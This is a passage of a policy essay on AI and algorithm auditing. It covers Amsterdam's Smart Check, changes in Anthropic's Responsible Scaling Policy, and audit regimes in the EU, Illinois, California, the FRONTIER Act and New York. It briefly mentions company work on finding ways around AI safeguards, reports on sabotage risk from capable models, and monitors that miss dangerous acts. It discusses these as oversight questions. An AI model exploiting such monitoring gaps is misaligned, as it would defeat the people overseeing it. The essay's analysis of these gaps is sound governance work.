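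The 2023 draft concludes that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to show that a tool avoids the flaws before anyone uses it. It includes 27 questions for them to answer. The presumption doesn't apply equally to every tool, because some can do more damage than others. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday can do little damage, while a court that detains someone before trial does a great deal, and the defendant can't go to a different court. In the abstract of the published 2024 version, Wang and colleagues say instead that these tools fail "on their own terms" because of the flaws.

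An auditor can do much more with the second wording, because an audit can test whether a tool conforms to its developer's promises. Who should carry the burden of proof depends on how a society should treat people in its power. The two works therefore challenge a system's existence in different ways. The mulching algorithm achieves its owners' monstrous aim, while the tools that Wang and colleagues criticise often have a respectable aim and fail to achieve it.

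### Criteria that do cover the purpose

Some standards do cover whether a thing should exist, which is a serious objection to premise 2. For example, under the International Commission on Radiological Protection's *principle of justification*, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. Keeping doses low and within limits is a separate requirement.

Shoe shops in the mid-twentieth century used X-ray machines to show customers how well their shoes fitted. An inspector could have confirmed that a machine was well shielded and gave only a small dose. That would have been a poor reason to use it, because a shop assistant could check the fit by pressing on the toe.

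Drug regulators check that a factory makes a medicine properly, but they also ask whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. They do this in stages, before doctors can prescribe it widely.

In both fields the law gives a public authority the power to make the value judgement. The authority usually has to give reasons, and people who disagree can challenge it in court or vote for a government that will change the rules. Inspectors and laboratories supply the facts. Sometimes the authority makes the judgement in advance for a whole class of products. International radiation standards, for example, treat frivolous uses of radioactive material in toys and jewellery as unjustified, so an inspector who finds a radioactive toy doesn't need to weigh its benefits.

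An audit can therefore report that a system meets a criterion for being justified, but that finding has only as much authority as the people who wrote the criterion. If they write "the benefits must outweigh the risks" without explaining how to compare the two, the auditor has to make that judgement without a mandate. The same could happen with the word "adequate" in the draft federal bill.

*Proportionality*, a test that many courts use when a government interferes with people's rights, makes it easier to see where the auditor's expertise ends. For an algorithm that looks for welfare fraud, a court would ask four questions:

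- Is the aim legitimate?
- Does the algorithm help to achieve it?
- Would a less intrusive method work as well?
- Is the gain worth the burden on the people affected?

The auditor can test whether the algorithm helps and can gather evidence about other methods. Suppose the algorithm recovers €200,000 a year and puts 300 honest applicants through an investigation. The auditor can establish both figures, but no measurement can determine whether recovering that money justifies investigating those applicants.

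Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, offer a way to raise such questions before development starts. They borrow from *validity theory*, which social scientists use to judge whether a measure captures what it is meant to. Under their approach, designers record whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. An auditor could later check that record and challenge weak answers, such as a claim that arrests are a good measure of crime. The audit would then cover part of the system's purpose, though the designers would still be judging their own project.

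In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, a one-page proposal for a conference session, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) observe that an engineer or student who objects to a project typically has no say in whether it goes ahead, because someone more senior decides. They ask how practitioners could defend a refusal to their superiors, and whether the aim should be to stop a technology for good or only until there are rules for it. They don't answer these questions, but their proposal shows why a list of ethical criteria isn't enough unless someone also has the authority to refuse.

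### When a test defeats the purpose

Justifications usually include factual claims, such as that a tool will catch fraud or save lives. If a test shows such a claim is false, the justification that depends on it fails too. Amsterdam's *Smart Check*, an algorithm for finding welfare applications that needed investigation, is a good example because the city tried hard to build it responsibly.

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier scandal that eventually brought down the government, in which authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. Amsterdam began its own project, Smart Check, in 2021. According to the city's entry in the Dutch register of public algorithms, Smart Check learned from historical data and used 15 data points to decide which applications to send for further investigation. An employee then checked those applications.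 In the entry, the city listed its analysis of bias among the advantages of the approach and said it would decide after a pilot whether the approach was better for Amsterdam's citizens.

Early tests showed bias, so the city revised the model and piloted it on real applications. MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* later obtained several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed applicants. According to their investigation, published in 2025, the city found the system neither fair nor effective in the pilot. According to a summary on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, some biases remained, including one against women, and Amsterdam scrapped the system.

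The city ran the decisive test itself, so this was not a third-party audit, but an outside auditor could have drawn the same conclusion from the same results. Smart Check was supposed to detect fraud while protecting citizens' rights. Since it did neither well enough, the city didn't have to decide whether a tool that did both would be acceptable.

If the pilot had gone well, whether the system should exist would still have been an open question, because success would have removed only one objection. Some people would object even to an accurate and unbiased program that ranked welfare applicants by how suspicious they seemed. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who don't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Officials who judge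 what applicants would find acceptable could easily make the same mistake. In the same study, offering a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly.

Smart Check's failure also doesn't show that cities should stop investigating fraud. A failed test counts most against a goal when no other method could achieve it, and Amsterdam could still have employees select applications to investigate or check a random sample. Similarly, Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries for some scarce benefits, such as college places, where nobody can predict well who will do best.

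### Do audits make bad systems respectable?

In the satire by Keyes and colleagues, the fictional researchers anticipate the harsh criticism that their help may have given Logan-Nolan's actions "the stamp of scientific approval". The public may read "passed a fairness audit" as "fair", and staff who had doubts about the project may feel reassured. Debate may also shift from whether the company should collect old people to how long they should have to object. The company's executives are delighted that notices telling people they narrowly escaped selection also serve as free advertising.

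It is hard to say how often real audits help a bad product win public acceptance. An imaginary company isn't evidence that they do, and a company could win acceptance for a bad product without an audit. Still, companies advertise certificates because customers find them reassuring, so the worry is plausible.

But if every reputable auditor refused to examine systems with a doubtful purpose, the harms those systems cause would be harder to prove. Wang and colleagues report that many decision-making systems closed after researchers or journalists revealed how badly they performed. Epic, an American healthcare software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed that the tool had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A 2021 study found 0.63. After the study and a series of news reports, Epic stopped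 selling the one-size-fits-all version. Oregon withdrew a child-protection tool after critics published evidence of racial bias in a similar one.

These cases are good evidence for outside investigation but weaker evidence for audits that companies commission. Epic didn't choose the researchers who contradicted it or control what they could publish. An auditor who finds the same problem under a confidential contract may help the company improve its product without warning anyone who uses it.

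In the satire, the researchers first find out whom the algorithm selects, and then help the company select people more evenly. A real auditor can do the first without the second. Publishing the first table would have given prosecutors useful evidence, but helping with the redesign makes the researchers complicit. An auditor who thinks a system's purpose is indefensible can therefore document what it does, refuse to help improve it, and say prominently that the audit did not assess whether anyone should use it. Readers may still ignore that statement, and a company may leave it out of its advertisements, so it would help if the auditor had a right to correct misleading claims in public.

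### Risks that a developer accepts for other people

Frontier models are often audited mainly against the developer's own safety framework, and an auditor can confirm that the company followed it. But suppose the framework accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and the company stays within that limit. The company's owners may gain a great deal from the model, while most of the people who could be harmed had no part in choosing the limit. An audit that finds full compliance doesn't make the risk tolerable to them.

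Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that people can separate the two questions so neatly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objects to treating AI as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, so he thinks people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. He is right that the answers are connected, and compliance has real value because good safeguards can reduce an unacceptable risk to one worth taking. But someone still has to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits, and Amodei leads a company that makes money by building AI.

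Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is unusually open about who makes that comparison. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, requires the company to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", a member of staff, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rival models would pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve.

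Outsiders have two roles under the policy. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. The policy says this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside experts also review some Risk Reports and may publicly dispute their reasoning or their estimates of the overall risk. This second review deals much more directly with substance, but version 3.0 requires it only when the report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Even then, the reviewers can criticise the decision but have no power to change it.

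### When the company rewrites the criterion

A further weakness of auditing a company against its own policy is that the company can change the policy. In a small example from 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its RSP and reported on its policy updates page that it had completed one set of safety evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. The next version extended the interval to six months, so the same evaluations would have been well within the limit.

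The company had a sensible explanation. Its teams had used the extra days to get better at drawing out what the model could do, and it thought the longer interval would prevent rushed, low-quality tests. The company itself also disclosed the lapse. A change that turns a failure into a pass may therefore improve a policy, but an auditor who checks only the current version won't learn about the failure.

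Version 3.0 made a much larger change. The original policy required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Later versions promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 drops this commitment, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

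Suppose Anthropic had a more dangerous model, could not reduce its risk to an acceptable level, and released it because competitors were releasing similar ones. Under the previous version, an auditor would have had to record a breach unless Anthropic had used a footnote exception that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, the auditor would check that Anthropic had kept its existing protections, published its analysis, explained why it was going ahead and obtained the right approvals. If it had, the release would pass, even though the conduct and the danger would be the same as under the previous version.

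Anthropic also raised a threshold. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic replaced it with a much higher threshold: a model that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. A model that could replace junior researchers but not double the pace of progress would now fall below the threshold. Some scrutiny remains, because Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and its Risk Reports may cover some of what the written explanation would have contained.

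### Anthropic's reasons, and the replies

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

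Anthropic (2026) added more practical reasons in its announcement of the new version. The old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

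Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit when a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any audit against a self-written standard has this problem, because the company gains more from an optimistic answer when an honest one would have harsher consequences.

They were initially critical of the change but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and stopped, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third to keeping a promise the company wouldn't honour. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", since it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

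People disagree about how firm a promise the old policy made. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from the newsletter thezvi, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, making later promises harder to trust.

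A company's policy can allow revisions and still lead employees, customers and legislators to expect that the company will stop when it says it will. An auditor can establish what the policy's text allowed, including the footnotes, but not whether it was fair to rely on the general impression it gave.

Anthropic's reasons also concern what a company should do in a competitive market, which is a separate question from whether the public should accept the result. If the collective action argument is correct, every developer could have a good reason to continue, and could pass an audit against its own framework, while the combined risk remained too high for everyone else. Anthropic comes close to acknowledging this in Version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Version 3.0 also recommends that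 third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate.

Until someone has that power, auditors can at least make changes to the criteria visible. An audit report could name the version of the policy it used, list what had changed since the last audit and state whether the company's conduct would have passed under the earlier rules. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by publishing old versions and a record of changes. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders competing for rewards. The company set this goal, did the comparison and declared success in October 2026, almost three months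 early. An outside auditor could check the comparison, but would need a different criterion to judge whether the goal was ambitious enough.

Anthropic paused even after dropping the pledge. A July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where the rules don't require it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Unless one of the policy's narrow conditions for a compulsory delay applied, an auditor checking compliance would have no grounds to fault Anthropic for skipping such a pause or ending it early.

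## Who decides whether a system may be built or used, and what do audits add?

A developer that writes its own criteria also decides what auditors can count as a failure. Legislators can take away some of that power by banning a use, writing the criteria themselves or giving someone the authority to stop a release. Few of the laws passed so far do any of these things.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of the measures in the table. In the United States, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of large developers, while two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate auditors. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create licensed private verifiers. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software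 since 2023. The table shows where each measure stood at the start of December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Who sets the criterion | Who checks | When | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: banned uses | In force since February 2025 | Legislature | National authorities | Once a suspected breach comes to light | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Legislature, with detail from standards bodies | Usually the provider itself | Before sale or use, and after a substantial change | No lawful sale until the provider fixes the fault; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
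| EU: most powerful general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Legislature and a code of practice | The developer, outside evaluators and the Commission | Before release and during the model's life | The Commission can restrict or recall the model; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Illinois | Signed; audits start in January 2028 | Largely the developer | A third party that the developer hires | Every year | Public report; penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
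| California | Signed; auditors must register by January 2029 | Existing state laws | Registered auditors | No required time | An auditor can lose its registration |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Congress, the Department of Commerce and the verifiers | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | At least every six months | Recommended corrections; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
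| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies | Outside auditors | No legal timetable | No legal penalty |
| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | City | An independent auditor that the employer or vendor hires | In the year before use | No minimum score; fines of up to $1,500 for using a tool without an audit |

### The European Union

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, and reading the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't make mood-monitoring software lawful by showing that it is accurate, or equally accurate for every ethnic group. The legislature has already judged the purpose, so an auditor can usefully add only evidence that a system falls under the ban. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus add AI-generated intimate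 imagery and child sexual abuse material to the list from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*High-risk* systems are lawful but need a conformity assessment. The category covers software for hiring, credit, education, policing and public benefits, and would probably have included Amsterdam's Smart Check. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself, and no outsider has to review the system before it is used. The provider checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

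Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems whose providers haven't fully applied recognised standards, and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. This comes closer to addressing whether a city should use the system at all, but the city does the assessment itself, and the Act sets no level of harm at which it must stop.

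Most of these checks were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, but developers who sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In that second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

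Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, require access to a model through an API or to its source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Because the Commission chooses the experts, they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a model the developer hosts, an auditor's finding can therefore lead directly to a decision about whether anyone may use it.

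### Illinois

California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Illinois act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, does the same and adds the annual audit. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require such an audit, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026).

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which mostly requires the developer to write a framework and follow it. In the engrossed text (the version that a chamber passes before officials prepare the final copy), the framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model weights and risks from internal use. A framework that ignored internal use would fail the audit, but one that covered it with an undemanding test would pass,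 provided the company ran the test.

Illinois requires the auditor to report any deviation from a company's framework and the reason for it. This makes it harder for the company to break its commitments unnoticed, but it can still weaken the framework beforehand, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the audit rule's $500 million revenue threshold. Publicity could matter more than the fine, because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

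The Illinois General Assembly's text grants the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents. It doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the systems, so an auditor might see little more than documents.

The act also leaves open who is qualified to audit. Auditors must show competence and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. In an opinion article in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski point out that no licence, registry or disciplinary board backs these requirements. They founded a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from an official profession, but the act's text supports their point. The act forbids financial interests, and an unpaid research project isn't clearly one, so they go too far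 when they suggest that it forbids evaluators from having research relationships with developers.

### California

California does almost the reverse of Illinois: it regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years and describe each audit's limitations in the report.

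SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. An auditor who demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can apply to become an *independent verification organisation*, or IVO. Customers would know from the title that the state had examined the auditor's qualifications and methods, but not whether any particular AI system was safe.

An early version of the bill was much stronger, according to the official digests on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a state-approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and anyone suing over an injury or property damage would have had to prove otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to obtain certificates, and perhaps to look for the body that granted them most easily. In the law as passed, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case, so a court can give more weight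 to a thorough audit than to a superficial one.

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The state must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the registry during 2027, although Mondaq's summary gives both 1 May and 1 December as the registry's deadline. The order also convened national experts, whose recommendations were due by 16 November 2026. They had to consider whether IVOs should work inside frontier developers, whether California should require a government-verified "kill switch", and whether IVOs should verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. If the state adopted this last idea, IVOs would have audits that they must carry out.

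### The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits and risks

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of audit. A *large* frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would commission a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. This resembles the Illinois audit, except that the auditor would also have access to staff and systems. A *very large* developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would also hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate for both internal and released models. It would send its reports to the company and the department at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate changes before the government saw them.

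Under the bill's definition of "adequate", the company must reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no maximum risk and allows more risk when the expected benefits are larger, although CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* shortens the bill's phrase to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk".

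Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. If the verifier multiplies the probability of harm by its size, which the bill doesn't require, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At one in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. The verdict depends on a tenfold difference in a probability that no current test can measure. The verifier would also have to put a value on lives and decide whether a company's profits count the same as benefits to the people at risk.

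These are judgements about whether a model is justified. In medicine and radiation protection, a public authority makes this kind of judgement. Under the bill, Congress would set the general principle, each verifier would propose its own measures and methods when it applied for a licence, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would decide whether they were good enough. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into law because methods can change as models do. That is an advantage, since even the best tests can become outdated within months. The disadvantage is that two licensed verifiers could weigh the same benefits and risks differently, and the developer would choose between them.

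A bad report would not by itself stop a release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves the release decision with developers, who have a strong incentive to go ahead. The government could step in only for an *imminent* catastrophic risk (one that is present or impending). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90-day period on a final one. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

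This leaves a wide gap between "inadequate" and "imminent". A verifier might conclude that a company's monitoring would miss one dangerous act in five. That is a serious weakness but not an imminent disaster, so the verifier could recommend a better monitor while the company kept using the model. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early.

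The bill's future is uncertain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December. OpenAI supports the audit requirement, though not the entire bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might continue without Obernolte. Democrats won the House in November, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January must be reintroduced.

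The July version would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, so it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Trahan's rewrite would override only weaker state laws. It would also require audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

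A voluntary promise can still have an effect, because staff, investors and journalists can ask whether a company has appointed its auditor, and a company that hasn't would have to explain why. But each company can choose its own auditor, scope and standard and still satisfy the accord. Two companies could both report a successful audit even if one let outsiders examine its training runs and the other only showed them its policies.

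### New York's hiring law: what a required audit achieved

New York City has required audits of some AI tools for several years. Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in choosing whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

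The main measure is the *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects people, it is

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the group selected most often.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

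Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer must publish the 0.6 but can decide to keep using the tool. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and a rejected applicant could still sue under other laws.

The measurement also leaves out age and disability, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would be worthless but have impact ratios close to 1. The published figures may come mostly from other companies, because the rules let an employer rely on pooled data from several users of the same tool under certain conditions. One customer could have a ratio of 0.6 even if the ratio across all the vendor's customers is 0.95.

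For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some didn't use such software, and others could decide that theirs fell outside the law. The city's rules cover only tools whose output an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other factor or uses to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that keeps a human in the process can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

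The city's own checks did little to resolve this. In a 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer has used. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

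New York had too few bias audits to provide good evidence about whether they work. Its experience is more useful for deciding how to write an audit law. The Illinois act avoids the worst problem because revenue and computing power determine who must comply, and a company can't easily dispute either. But like New York's law, it sets no minimum standard, so a developer could publish an accurate and unfavourable report, promise improvements and carry on.

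### Can a market of verifiers be trusted?

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, has made the best-known case for licensed private verifiers. He argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislators can write rules, so he wants the government to set the outcome, license several organisations to check for it and let them compete to develop better methods. Verifiers that did poor work would lose their licences. Freedman also hopes to separate factual questions about a model from political decisions about what companies must do. Fathom has been influential, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source of California's bill.

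The policy analyst Scholl replies in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competition will reward verifiers for being quick, cheap and lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies, which also had government approval, to grade them. If one agency wouldn't award the top grade, the bank could go to a rival, so an honest agency lost business immediately. The penalty for a bad rating might come years later and was never large enough to threaten the firm.

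Scholl thinks customers may not correct this. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because their own building could burn down, but the buyer of an AI model may be content with a lenient verifier because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. He also doubts that technical findings can stay out of politics, noting that evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't protected them from political attack.

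His comparison fits the early version of SB 813 better than it fits the FRONTIER Act. He was criticising a scheme much like SB 813's, in which developers choose to take part in return for some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest companies and forbid material misrepresentations in reports. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A lenient verifier would therefore risk its whole business, unlike the rating agencies.

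The threat works only if someone notices that a verifier is lax. Suppose a lax verifier approves safeguards that leave a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. It would have about a 90% chance of collecting fees for ten years without a catastrophe (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). If Commerce waited for disasters, the penalty would come too late to protect the public and probably too late to influence the verifier. To make the threat credible, Commerce would need to repeat some of the verifiers' work.

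The FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose and pay its verifier, as Illinois does. Both ban financial interests between developer and verifier, and Illinois forbids payments that depend on the result. An auditor can obey all these rules and still risk losing next year's contract by writing a harsh report. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund instead. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

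### The Gujarat experiment

Good experimental evidence exists on who should choose and pay auditors, but it comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, the law required many polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

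They followed 473 plants for two years. About half, chosen at random, continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers returned to some plants unannounced and repeated the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

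Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

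The experiment strongly supports the worry about auditors who depend on their clients. It also shows that better audits can change companies' behavior as well as auditors' reports. The researchers introduced the changes to auditing together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties and even close them. An honest audit of an AI developer might achieve less if nobody could act on it.

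Scholl objects that assigning verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. But the accuracy payments in Gujarat suggest another way to compete. Commerce could give more assignments, or higher fees, to verifiers whose findings held up when someone else repeated the work. Verifiers would then compete to impress Commerce instead of the developer.

It is hard to define "accurate" for an AI audit because nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe a second time, as an engineer can recheck a chimney with another probe. Other parts of the audit are easier to check. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, reread the decision records, or plant a known flaw in a copy of the model and see whether the verifier finds it. These checks would expose a careless verifier, but not one that shared everyone else's blind spots.

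Random assignment also needs enough auditors. With three qualified teams and five large developers, each team would often audit the same developer again, and it might still hope for other work from that company. A rule against selling consultancy to audited companies would help with the second problem. None of the American regimes in the table includes random assignment or a common fund. The Commission's power to appoint its own experts comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement, but it covers investigations the Commission chooses to open, not routine audits.

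### When should public bodies do the auditing?

A government could avoid the problem of lenient private auditors by doing the audits itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines when governments do this in other industries. It compares nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. For each, it estimates how uncertain and serious the risks were, how hard compliance was to verify, how sensitive the information was and how concentrated the market was.

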